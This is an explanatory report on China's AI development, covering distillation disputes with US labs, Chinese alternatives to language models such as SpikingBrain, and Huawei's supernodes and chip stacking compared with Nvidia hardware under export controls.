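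China's commerce ministry rejected this as groundless. As Chen and Li (2026) reported in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, a spokesperson called distillation a neutral technique that developers use worldwide, including in the United States, and accused Washington of a double standard. Beijing had already made a similar accusation against US firms in July, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026).

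The ministry is right that distillation is an ordinary technique. Anthropic also calls it legitimate when a company distils its own models. DeepSeek did this for V4, training separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics and coding and then distilling them into one. But Anthropic's complaint is about fake accounts and competitors' use of its model, which the ministry's general defence of distillation does not address.

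It is harder to say how much distillation helped, because the companies' logs can show who sent requests but not what the answers contributed to a finished model. The agencies write of "billions of tokens" from American models. Even 100 billion would be only 0.3% of the 33 trillion tokens used to train V4-Pro, so American answers cannot have supplied most of such a model's knowledge. They could still matter a great deal, because good worked examples are most valuable late in training, when a developer teaches a model to reason and carry out tasks.

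The dispute over Moonshot's Kimi K3 shows how hard it is to tell whether Chinese models are taking a different path. In July 2026 the White House technology official Michael Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Researchers replied that evidence was lacking, and some pointed to Kimi K3's technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

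Fable 5 seems to have played at most a limited role in Kimi K3's training. By Raschka's figures, it came out about six weeks before Kratsios made his claim, probably too late to have shaped more than the last stages of training. Kimi K3 also matched only an older and weaker closed model. Neither point rules out distillation from earlier versions of Claude.

Distillation on the alleged scale would mean that the Chinese companies were directly following the leader's path. They would also depend on American firms continuing to release better models and failing to block them from distilling those models.

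### Betting against language models

Some Chinese scientists doubt that language models can become general AI, meaning AI that matches human abilities across most mental tasks. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025), a report for Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), collects their views. One of them, Zhu Songchun, who heads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), compares China's progress with language models to climbing Mount Everest when the goal is to reach the moon.

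BIGAI opened in 2020 with support from Beijing's city government and the science ministry (Johnson 2025, *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*). Zhu wants an AI that can handle tasks nobody defined in advance, set tasks for itself and act on built-in values instead of patterns in data. His proposed test covers vision, language, movement, learning and adherence to certain personal and social values. The test is therefore hard to compare with those that developers use for Kimi or Claude, and Hannas and colleagues report no scores for a BIGAI system on the developers' tests.

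They nevertheless think China's interest in such alternatives could prove worthwhile. They compare it to the state's early investment in solar panels, batteries and electric vehicles, and warn that American companies may have no alternative if language models fall short of expectations. They are making the argument for changing lanes, although they do not use the slogan.

The CSET team shows that many Chinese researchers see faults in language models, but it has weaker evidence that these researchers are abandoning them. Several of the 24 papers it lists as examples are about adapting language models or understanding them better. Tang Jie, one of the critics it quotes, founded the language-model company Zhipu and thinks scaling "still has a long way to go". The study dates from January 2025, and its claim that language models lack a real ability to reason is less convincing now, because developers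 have since made large gains by training models to work through a problem at length before answering.

CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* (May 2025) groups better algorithms with fundamentally different systems as possible Chinese routes to general AI. The difference matters for the slogan because American labs can easily adopt a better algorithm for training Transformers, like DeepSeek's, while a fundamentally different system might make some of their experience less useful.

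Embodied AI is another candidate. The idea is that an AI will learn more by acting in the world, through robots, vehicles or simulations, than by studying text and images. *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes strong official support. Beijing, for instance, plans to deploy some 10,000 embodied robots and build an industry worth 100 billion yuan by 2027.

But much of this work relies on language models. China's industry ministry wants humanoid robots with a "brain" that uses large AI models, and the neuroscientist Pu Muming says a language model can serve as that brain. The CSET team concedes that it is hard to tell how much of the research will speed up general AI and how much will only produce better robots. China could do very well in robotics even if the research does little for general AI.

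### SpikingBrain: a different design in numbers

*SpikingBrain* (Pan, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes an alternative much more precisely. The team, at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, built two brain-inspired models, one with 7 billion parameters and one with 76 billion.

The smaller model, SpikingBrain-7B, differs from a standard Transformer in two main ways. A standard Transformer relates every token to every earlier one, so a text ten times as long takes about a hundred times as much of this work. SpikingBrain-7B combines a running summary of fixed size with direct comparison of the nearest 4,000 or so tokens, so the work grows only about tenfold. The second change imitates nerve cells, which fire only when their input is strong enough. The researchers convert the signals inside the model into small counts of "spikes". Many of these counts are zero, and specially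 designed chips could skip them.

The team built both models by converting Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5-7B and training the result on about 150 billion more tokens, using hundreds of chips from the Chinese company MetaX. Alibaba had already trained Qwen on 18 trillion tokens, so the small amount of new data, less than 1% of Qwen's, mostly shows how much SpikingBrain inherited from Qwen.

The conversion reduced accuracy somewhat. The team tested the two models with different software, so each is compared with a separate set of Qwen scores.

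| Test | SpikingBrain-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | SpikingBrain-76B | Qwen2.5-7B (other software) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 65.8 | 74.2 | 73.6 | 75.3 |
| CMMLU (knowledge, in Chinese) | 71.6 | 81.7 | 78.8 | 81.5 |
| C-Eval (exams, in Chinese) | 69.8 | 81.6 | 78.9 | 81.7 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 70.9 | 72.8 | 73.3 | 73.4 |
| ARC-C (school science) | 43.3 | 44.0 | 42.0 | 43.6 |

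Both models score below Qwen on all five tests. The larger one comes close, but it has more than ten times as many parameters as the model it came from and uses 12 billion of them for each token. The smaller one compares better with other ordinary models of its size. It beats Meta's Llama 3.1 8B narrowly on MMLU and by a wide margin on the two Chinese tests, though Llama was trained on little Chinese text. It scores lower than Llama on HellaSwag and ARC-C.

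The speed gains are real but depend on very long texts. In the team's tests on Nvidia H100 chips, SpikingBrain-7B began its answer 26.5 times sooner than Qwen when the input was one million tokens long. Its better-known figure, a speedup of more than 100 times at four million tokens, is an extrapolation, because the researchers could not run Qwen at that length. At 128,000 tokens on MetaX chips, the model was between 1.4 and 2.75 times as fast, depending on the software. The team also estimates that each calculation would use 97.7% less energy than in a standard number format, but this assumes ideal chips of a kind the team did not use.

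The next version gave up less accuracy. *SpikingBrain2.0* (Pan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) converted the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B into a 5-billion-parameter model that keeps over 95% of the original's average score and answers about ten times sooner at four million tokens. To get there, the team moved closer to the mainstream. A quarter of the model's attention layers again look up exact earlier tokens, using a method that Moonshot had helped develop, and the team trained the model on Nvidia chips instead of MetaX ones.

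SpikingBrain has matched some ordinary models of its size on general tasks, but it falls slightly short of the Qwen models it was converted from and further short of Kimi and Claude. Its most useful ideas may soon be shared with mainstream models. Pan and colleagues write that many large commercial models already use similar conversions to handle long texts more efficiently.

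## Chinese AI chips: can other designs make up for older manufacturing?

Other designs can partly make up for older manufacturing, but they need many more chips and much more electricity. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, joins up to 1,024 of them into a "supernode", a group linked so tightly that it works almost as one machine. By the published specifications, this supernode is slower than a single Nvidia rack of 72 chips and draws seven to eight times as much power. Chinese engineers are also stacking circuits and moving memory closer to the processor, but Huawei does not expect to stack the logic of its AI chips until about 2030. Chinese AI labs still rely heavily on Nvidia.

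### What the export controls block

Chip factories print circuits onto silicon with light. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Export controls keep these machines out of China, as the business school IMD explains in *Huawei's innovation strategy as old rules stop working* (2026). The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *China using "chip stacking" to reach performance of embargoed Nvidia GPUs* reports that US controls also cover the production of logic chips, which do the calculating, at 14 nanometres (nm) and below, and of DRAM, the usual working memory, at 18 nm and below. These figures are names for generations of manufacturing technology and no longer measure any particular part of a chip.

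Chinese factories can print quite fine patterns with older machines by exposing the same layer several times. But each extra exposure takes time and adds a chance of error, which raises the cost and lowers the yield, the share of finished chips that work.

In late 2020, Huawei lost access to TSMC, the Taiwanese company that leads the world in chip manufacturing. Huawei had been the only customer for TSMC's first EUV process and one of the first for the more advanced process that followed, according to SemiAnalysis. When Huawei returned to designing its own phone processors in 2023, it had to use an older kind of process at the Chinese manufacturer SMIC. The top speed of these processors rose only from 2.6 to 2.75 gigahertz over the next two years.

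### The case for leaving Nvidia's route

Wei Shaojun, a Tsinghua University professor and vice chairman of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, made the most sweeping argument for a new route in a November 2025 speech, available in English in Geopolitechs' *Top Chinese chip expert*. He said that the models, chip designs and software used in AI all depend on Nvidia, and that China has only about a seventh of America's computing power. Because China cannot get the best chip manufacturing, he urged it to "decisively abandon the U.S. technological route".

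Wei proposed stacking 14 nm logic with 18 nm DRAM to shorten the distance data travels. He said such chips could perform comparably to Nvidia's 4 nm chips and, in a very large computing centre, would use 85% less energy than conventional designs and cost 57% as much. He gave no test results and did not name the conventional system he was comparing them with. Tom's Hardware's *China's hybrid-bonded AI accelerators could rival Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs* objected that there was no evidence that such a solution existed or that China could build it.

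Huawei's chip chief, He Tingbo, made a different argument in a May 2026 speech called "New Semiconductor Path in Practice". She set it out more fully in *A Time Scaling Theory for Multi-Layer Electronic Systems*, published that August. For decades, chipmakers measured progress by how small they could make transistors, the tiny switches that chips are built from. She argues that smaller transistors were useful mainly because they saved time, since they switched faster and signals had less distance to travel. Engineers can also save time by shortening the wires inside a chip or speeding up the links between chips. She calls this "τ scaling", after the Greek letter engineers use for a time constant.

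Gasgoo's *Huawei Unveils "Tao (τ) Law"* quotes her as saying that the new chips "can absolutely rival the alternative path". Huawei (2026) expects its high-end chips to match the transistor density of a 1.4 nm process by 2031.

Wei and He Tingbo both argue for changing lanes without using the slogan, but state media and at least one company do use its imagery. In November 2026 People's Daily Online called a video about a Beijing chip firm 换道"芯"生, a pun on "changing lanes to a new life" in which the character for "chip" replaces "new". Its producers say the traditional route of GPUs, the type of chip Nvidia sells, has nearly reached its limit. That is doubtful, since Nvidia says its newest rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, can train a model with a quarter of the GPUs the previous generation needed.

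### Linking many weaker chips

Supernodes, which link many chips together, are the Chinese approach with the most machines in use. An AI model too large for one chip has to be split across many, which then spend time waiting for data from each other. Faster links reduce the waiting. Tao explains in *从Atlas 950 SuperPoD真机首秀，看WAIC 2026释放的信号* (2026) that Huawei uses electrical connections inside each cabinet and optical fibre between cabinets, because electrical links of the kind Nvidia uses become unreliable beyond about a metre. Tao presents this design as a way to compensate for individual chips that may be eight to ten years behind Nvidia's on some measures.

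By September 2026, customers had installed more than 1,000 supernodes built from Huawei's older Ascend 910C chip, and supernodes with the newer Ascend 950 had entered commercial use, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry's first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). In July 2026, Huawei showed a machine with 1,024 of the newer chips at a Shanghai conference. It has also announced a version with 8,192 chips, which would fill 128 computing cabinets and 32 communication cabinets and cover about 1,000 square metres, according to Techzine's *Huawei unveils Atlas 950 SuperPoD for AI infrastructure*.

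Linking many chips into a supernode is hard to call a new lane, because Nvidia introduced a 72-GPU supernode in 2024 and Chinese firms followed, according to Leiphone's *12位AI芯片高管复盘WAIC*, which draws on interviews with executives at 12 chip and infrastructure companies. Huawei links more chips than Nvidia does because each of its chips is weaker.

One of the executives, Peng Li of the chipmaker MetaX, also thinks supernodes matter less for training models than for running them. During training, chips can exchange data while they calculate, so ordinary networks are good enough, but a user waiting for an answer notices every delay. If she is right, supernodes will help China more in serving models to users than in training better ones.

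### A Huawei supernode against an Nvidia rack

The newest pair of systems with published figures is Huawei's Atlas 950, which uses the Ascend 950DT chip, and Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72. Both were reaching customers in 2026. The comparison below uses FP8, a common format that stores each number in eight bits. One petaflop (PFLOPS) is a million billion calculations per second.

| | Huawei cabinet | Huawei supernode (16 cabinets) | Nvidia rack |
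|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 64 | 1,024 | 72 |
| Total speed | 58.8 PFLOPS | 941 PFLOPS | 1,260 PFLOPS |
| Speed per chip | 0.92 PFLOPS | 0.92 PFLOPS | 17.5 PFLOPS |
| Power | about 100 kW | about 1,600 kW | about 190–230 kW |
| Speed per watt | 0.59 trillion calculations per second | 0.59 trillion | 5.5–6.6 trillion |
| Fast memory | 6.1 TB | 98 TB | 20.7 TB |
| Total memory speed | 256 TB per second | 4,096 TB per second | up to 1,580 TB per second |

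The cabinet's figures come from Huawei, and the supernode's are those figures multiplied by 16. The Nvidia rack's speed and memory figures come from Nvidia's *DGX Vera Rubin NVL72*, and its power figure comes from *NVIDIA Rubin vs Blackwell*, by the server maker 2CRSi. All the speeds are theoretical maximums, which real workloads rarely reach. The calculation leaves out any separate communication cabinets, so it probably understates the supernode's power use.

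An Nvidia chip is therefore about 19 times as fast as a Huawei one, and the Nvidia rack does 9 to 11 times as much calculation per watt. Huawei would need about 1,370 chips and 2.1 megawatts to match one Nvidia rack. Huawei's 8,192-chip version would be about as fast as six Nvidia racks.

The gap is smaller in memory. The supernode has almost five times as much fast memory as the Nvidia rack and can read it 2.6 times as quickly, although the Nvidia rack still has about three times as much memory speed per watt. This matters because how fast a model generates text often depends more on memory than on calculation.

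In December 2026 the Chinese developer MiniMax said its M4 model could produce 1,589 tokens per second per chip on Huawei's Ascend 950DT. That matches rival models on Nvidia's GB300, a chip from the generation before Vera Rubin, as Downing reported in *MiniMax says its M4 model on Huawei's Ascend 950DT matches rivals* (2026). MiniMax achieved this partly by moving some stored data from the chip's scarce fast memory to ordinary solid-state drives. But it compared different models, so the result may owe as much to M4's design as to Huawei's chip. The result shows that a model built around a weaker chip can do well at this particular job, not that the two chips are equally good.

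Huawei plans to release its first Ascend 960 chips in early 2027. A supernode with 4,096 of them would reach 8,000 PFLOPS, according to TechNode. That is about 2 PFLOPS per chip, twice the speed of the Ascend 950DT but a ninth the speed of Nvidia's current chip.

### Stacking circuits

Huawei's stacking method, LogicFolding, splits a processor's circuits between two layers of silicon and joins the layers with very fine vertical connections, which is meant to shorten the wires. A wire's delay depends on its resistance multiplied by its capacitance (roughly, how much charge it takes to change the signal), and both grow with length. A simple wire that is 30% shorter therefore has about half the delay, since 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49.

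A whole processor gains much less, because signals also have to wait for transistors to switch. He Tingbo reports these results for a Kirin phone processor that Huawei scheduled for autumn 2026:

- Wires in a representative processing core became about 30% shorter.
- The number of transistors per square millimetre rose from 155 million to 238 million.
- The top speed rose by nearly 13%, to 3.1 gigahertz.
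- The power efficiency of the fastest cores improved by 41%.

These are substantial gains for one generation without a better process node. But the transistors are no smaller. Huawei fits more of them into the same area by adding a second layer of silicon, so a chip as dense as a 1.4 nm one would not necessarily be as fast or as efficient. Huawei also folded only selected parts of the processor. Its AI chips will not use the method until the Ascend 990, around 2030, according to He Tingbo's timetable.

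*Huawei's τ Chip Was Supposed to Melt?* (2026) argues that folding a chip makes it cooler, despite the worry that stacked circuits will overheat, because chips spend most of their energy moving data and folding shortens the wires. The paper acknowledges that the method's future depends on power.

Stacking is less clearly a change of lane than He Tingbo suggests. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the approach solid but pointed out that TSMC has worked on related techniques for a decade, according to IMD. The semiconductor analyst Hutcheson (2026) wrote in *Huawei's Strategic Assault on Moore's Law* that "there's little new here". TSMC's experience would carry over to stacking, which weakens the case for leapfrogging. TSMC can also stack chips made on better nodes.

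Some Chinese analysts are more hopeful, according to *Semiconductors*, a study by Duchâtel, Šebok and Chang (2025) for the Paris think tank Institut Montaigne. These analysts argue that competing in new ways of designing and packaging chips is less daunting than competing to shrink transistors, because everyone starts from a more level position. Duchâtel, Šebok and Chang themselves consider TSMC still far ahead in advanced packaging, and South Korean firms still far ahead in the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need.

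### Moving memory closer and replacing the GPU

Wei's proposal depends on placing memory very close to the circuits that calculate, or doing some of the calculation inside the memory itself. This could save a lot of energy, because moving data accounts for over 80% of the energy used in a large AI cluster, according to He Tingbo's estimate.

She also gives a geometric reason for putting memory on top of a processor instead of beside it. Doubling the length of a chip's sides quadruples the area for calculation but only doubles the edge through which data can enter, so larger chips are harder to supply with data from the sides. The number of connections across the whole surface would grow as fast as the area. Huawei plans to move memory, power and optical links onto the surface in the 2030s.

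Smaller companies are trying this sooner. Dongfang Suanxin (东方算芯) had just released its first product when Leiphone interviewed it in July 2026. The company advertises "14nm≈4nm" and combines stacked memory with circuits that software can rearrange for different tasks, much as Wei recommended. It calls this 换道突围 ("changing lanes to break out"), a phrase similar to the slogan. The release weakens the objection that nobody had built anything of the kind, but "14nm≈4nm" is the company's own claim, not a test result.

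Chips other than GPUs are already in wide use. Huawei designed its Ascend chips specifically for AI, and American companies are taking this approach too, as Google has with its TPU. In July 2026, the Chinese company Yixing Zhineng (奕行智能) presented a supernode that uses RISC-V, an open standard for the basic instructions a processor understands. Chinese firms can use RISC-V without depending on a foreign owner's licence, but it does not improve the manufacturing of their chips.

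### Power, production and software

China's plentiful, cheap electricity helps offset the higher power use of its AI systems, but the gap is very large. If a Huawei system needs ten times as much electricity for the same work, its electricity bill would still be five times as high at half the price per unit. He Tingbo herself warns that a supernode ten times as fast would exceed what the grid can supply if it also used ten times as much power. Still, a Chinese company that cannot buy Nvidia's latest rack may accept the higher bill, because the alternative is less computing power.

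Production volume is a more serious limit. Supernodes make up for weak chips by using more of them, so a country short of good chips needs far more chips in total. Huawei has shelved plans to sell its AI chips worldwide because demand in China exceeds supply (Shilov, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, 2026). Dong Longfei, an executive at the chipmaker Moore Threads, also said that computing power was in short supply (Yang, *WAIC 2026"超节点"密集登场 国产AI基础设施迈向系统级竞争时代*, 2026).

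Stacking could make the shortage worse. Suppose 80% of the chips on each of two wafers work, and a factory bonds the wafers together without sorting out the bad chips. Only 64% of the stacks will have two good layers (0.8 × 0.8), and each stack uses twice as much silicon as a single-layer chip. He Tingbo reports a yield of almost 100% when the chip includes spare connections, but this appears to describe the bonding and not the circuits in each layer. Designers can also add spare circuits, which take up some space.

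Optimists also point to demand. According to Duchâtel and colleagues, in November 2025 China began requiring state-funded data centres to use only domestic AI chips, and ordered those less than 30% complete to remove foreign chips. This gives Huawei and its Chinese rivals a guaranteed market. That demand cannot relieve a chip shortage in the short term, but it pays for new factories and gives manufacturers experience, much as demand for pocket calculators did for Japanese chipmakers.

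Some Chinese experts sum up the effect of export controls as "short-term pressure, long-term acceleration". Good evidence supports both parts of that claim. Huawei turned to stacking after it lost access to TSMC's best processes, but still cannot meet demand at home. Duchâtel and colleagues think China would keep pursuing self-sufficiency even if Washington relaxed the controls. They also report that one government researcher expects breakthroughs in 3–5 nm production by 2030, which would be progress on the established path.

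Nvidia's CUDA software is another obstacle. Huawei has made its own equivalent, CANN, open source, and about 3,500 developers a month were active in the project by August 2026, according to Tao. That is a small community for a system meant to replace CUDA. Duchâtel and colleagues point out that developers who train on domestic chips have to rebuild their whole set of tools. Still, the Shanghai company StepFun adapted its Step 3 model to Huawei's Ascend 910B, and Huawei says its older supernodes can train leading models without foreign chips.

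### What Chinese labs still get from Nvidia

The best-known Chinese models have relied heavily on Nvidia chips. DeepSeek's founder stockpiled tens of thousands of Nvidia GPUs from 2021, and the company trained its models on them. DeepSeek optimised its V3 model for Nvidia's H800 chip, and Alibaba optimised Qwen for the H20. According to Duchâtel and colleagues, Chinese developers still relied on tens of thousands of Nvidia chips in late 2025, while large American companies ran clusters of up to 100,000.

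Chinese companies can also use Nvidia chips without importing them, by renting computing power in data centres abroad. To restrict this, the US government introduced a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster explained that month that the rule requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Its effect will depend on how many licences the government grants.

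Moonshot makes the leading Chinese open-weight model. The Business Times reported in November 2026, citing unnamed sources, that the company expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas data centres. This is a worst-case forecast, but it suggests that Moonshot does not think domestic chips could quickly fill the gap.

Slower releases would also leave Moonshot further behind between launches. Suppose it releases a model that is three months behind the best American ones. If its next model comes six months later, Moonshot will be nine months behind just before that launch. If the next model takes a year, the gap will reach fifteen months.
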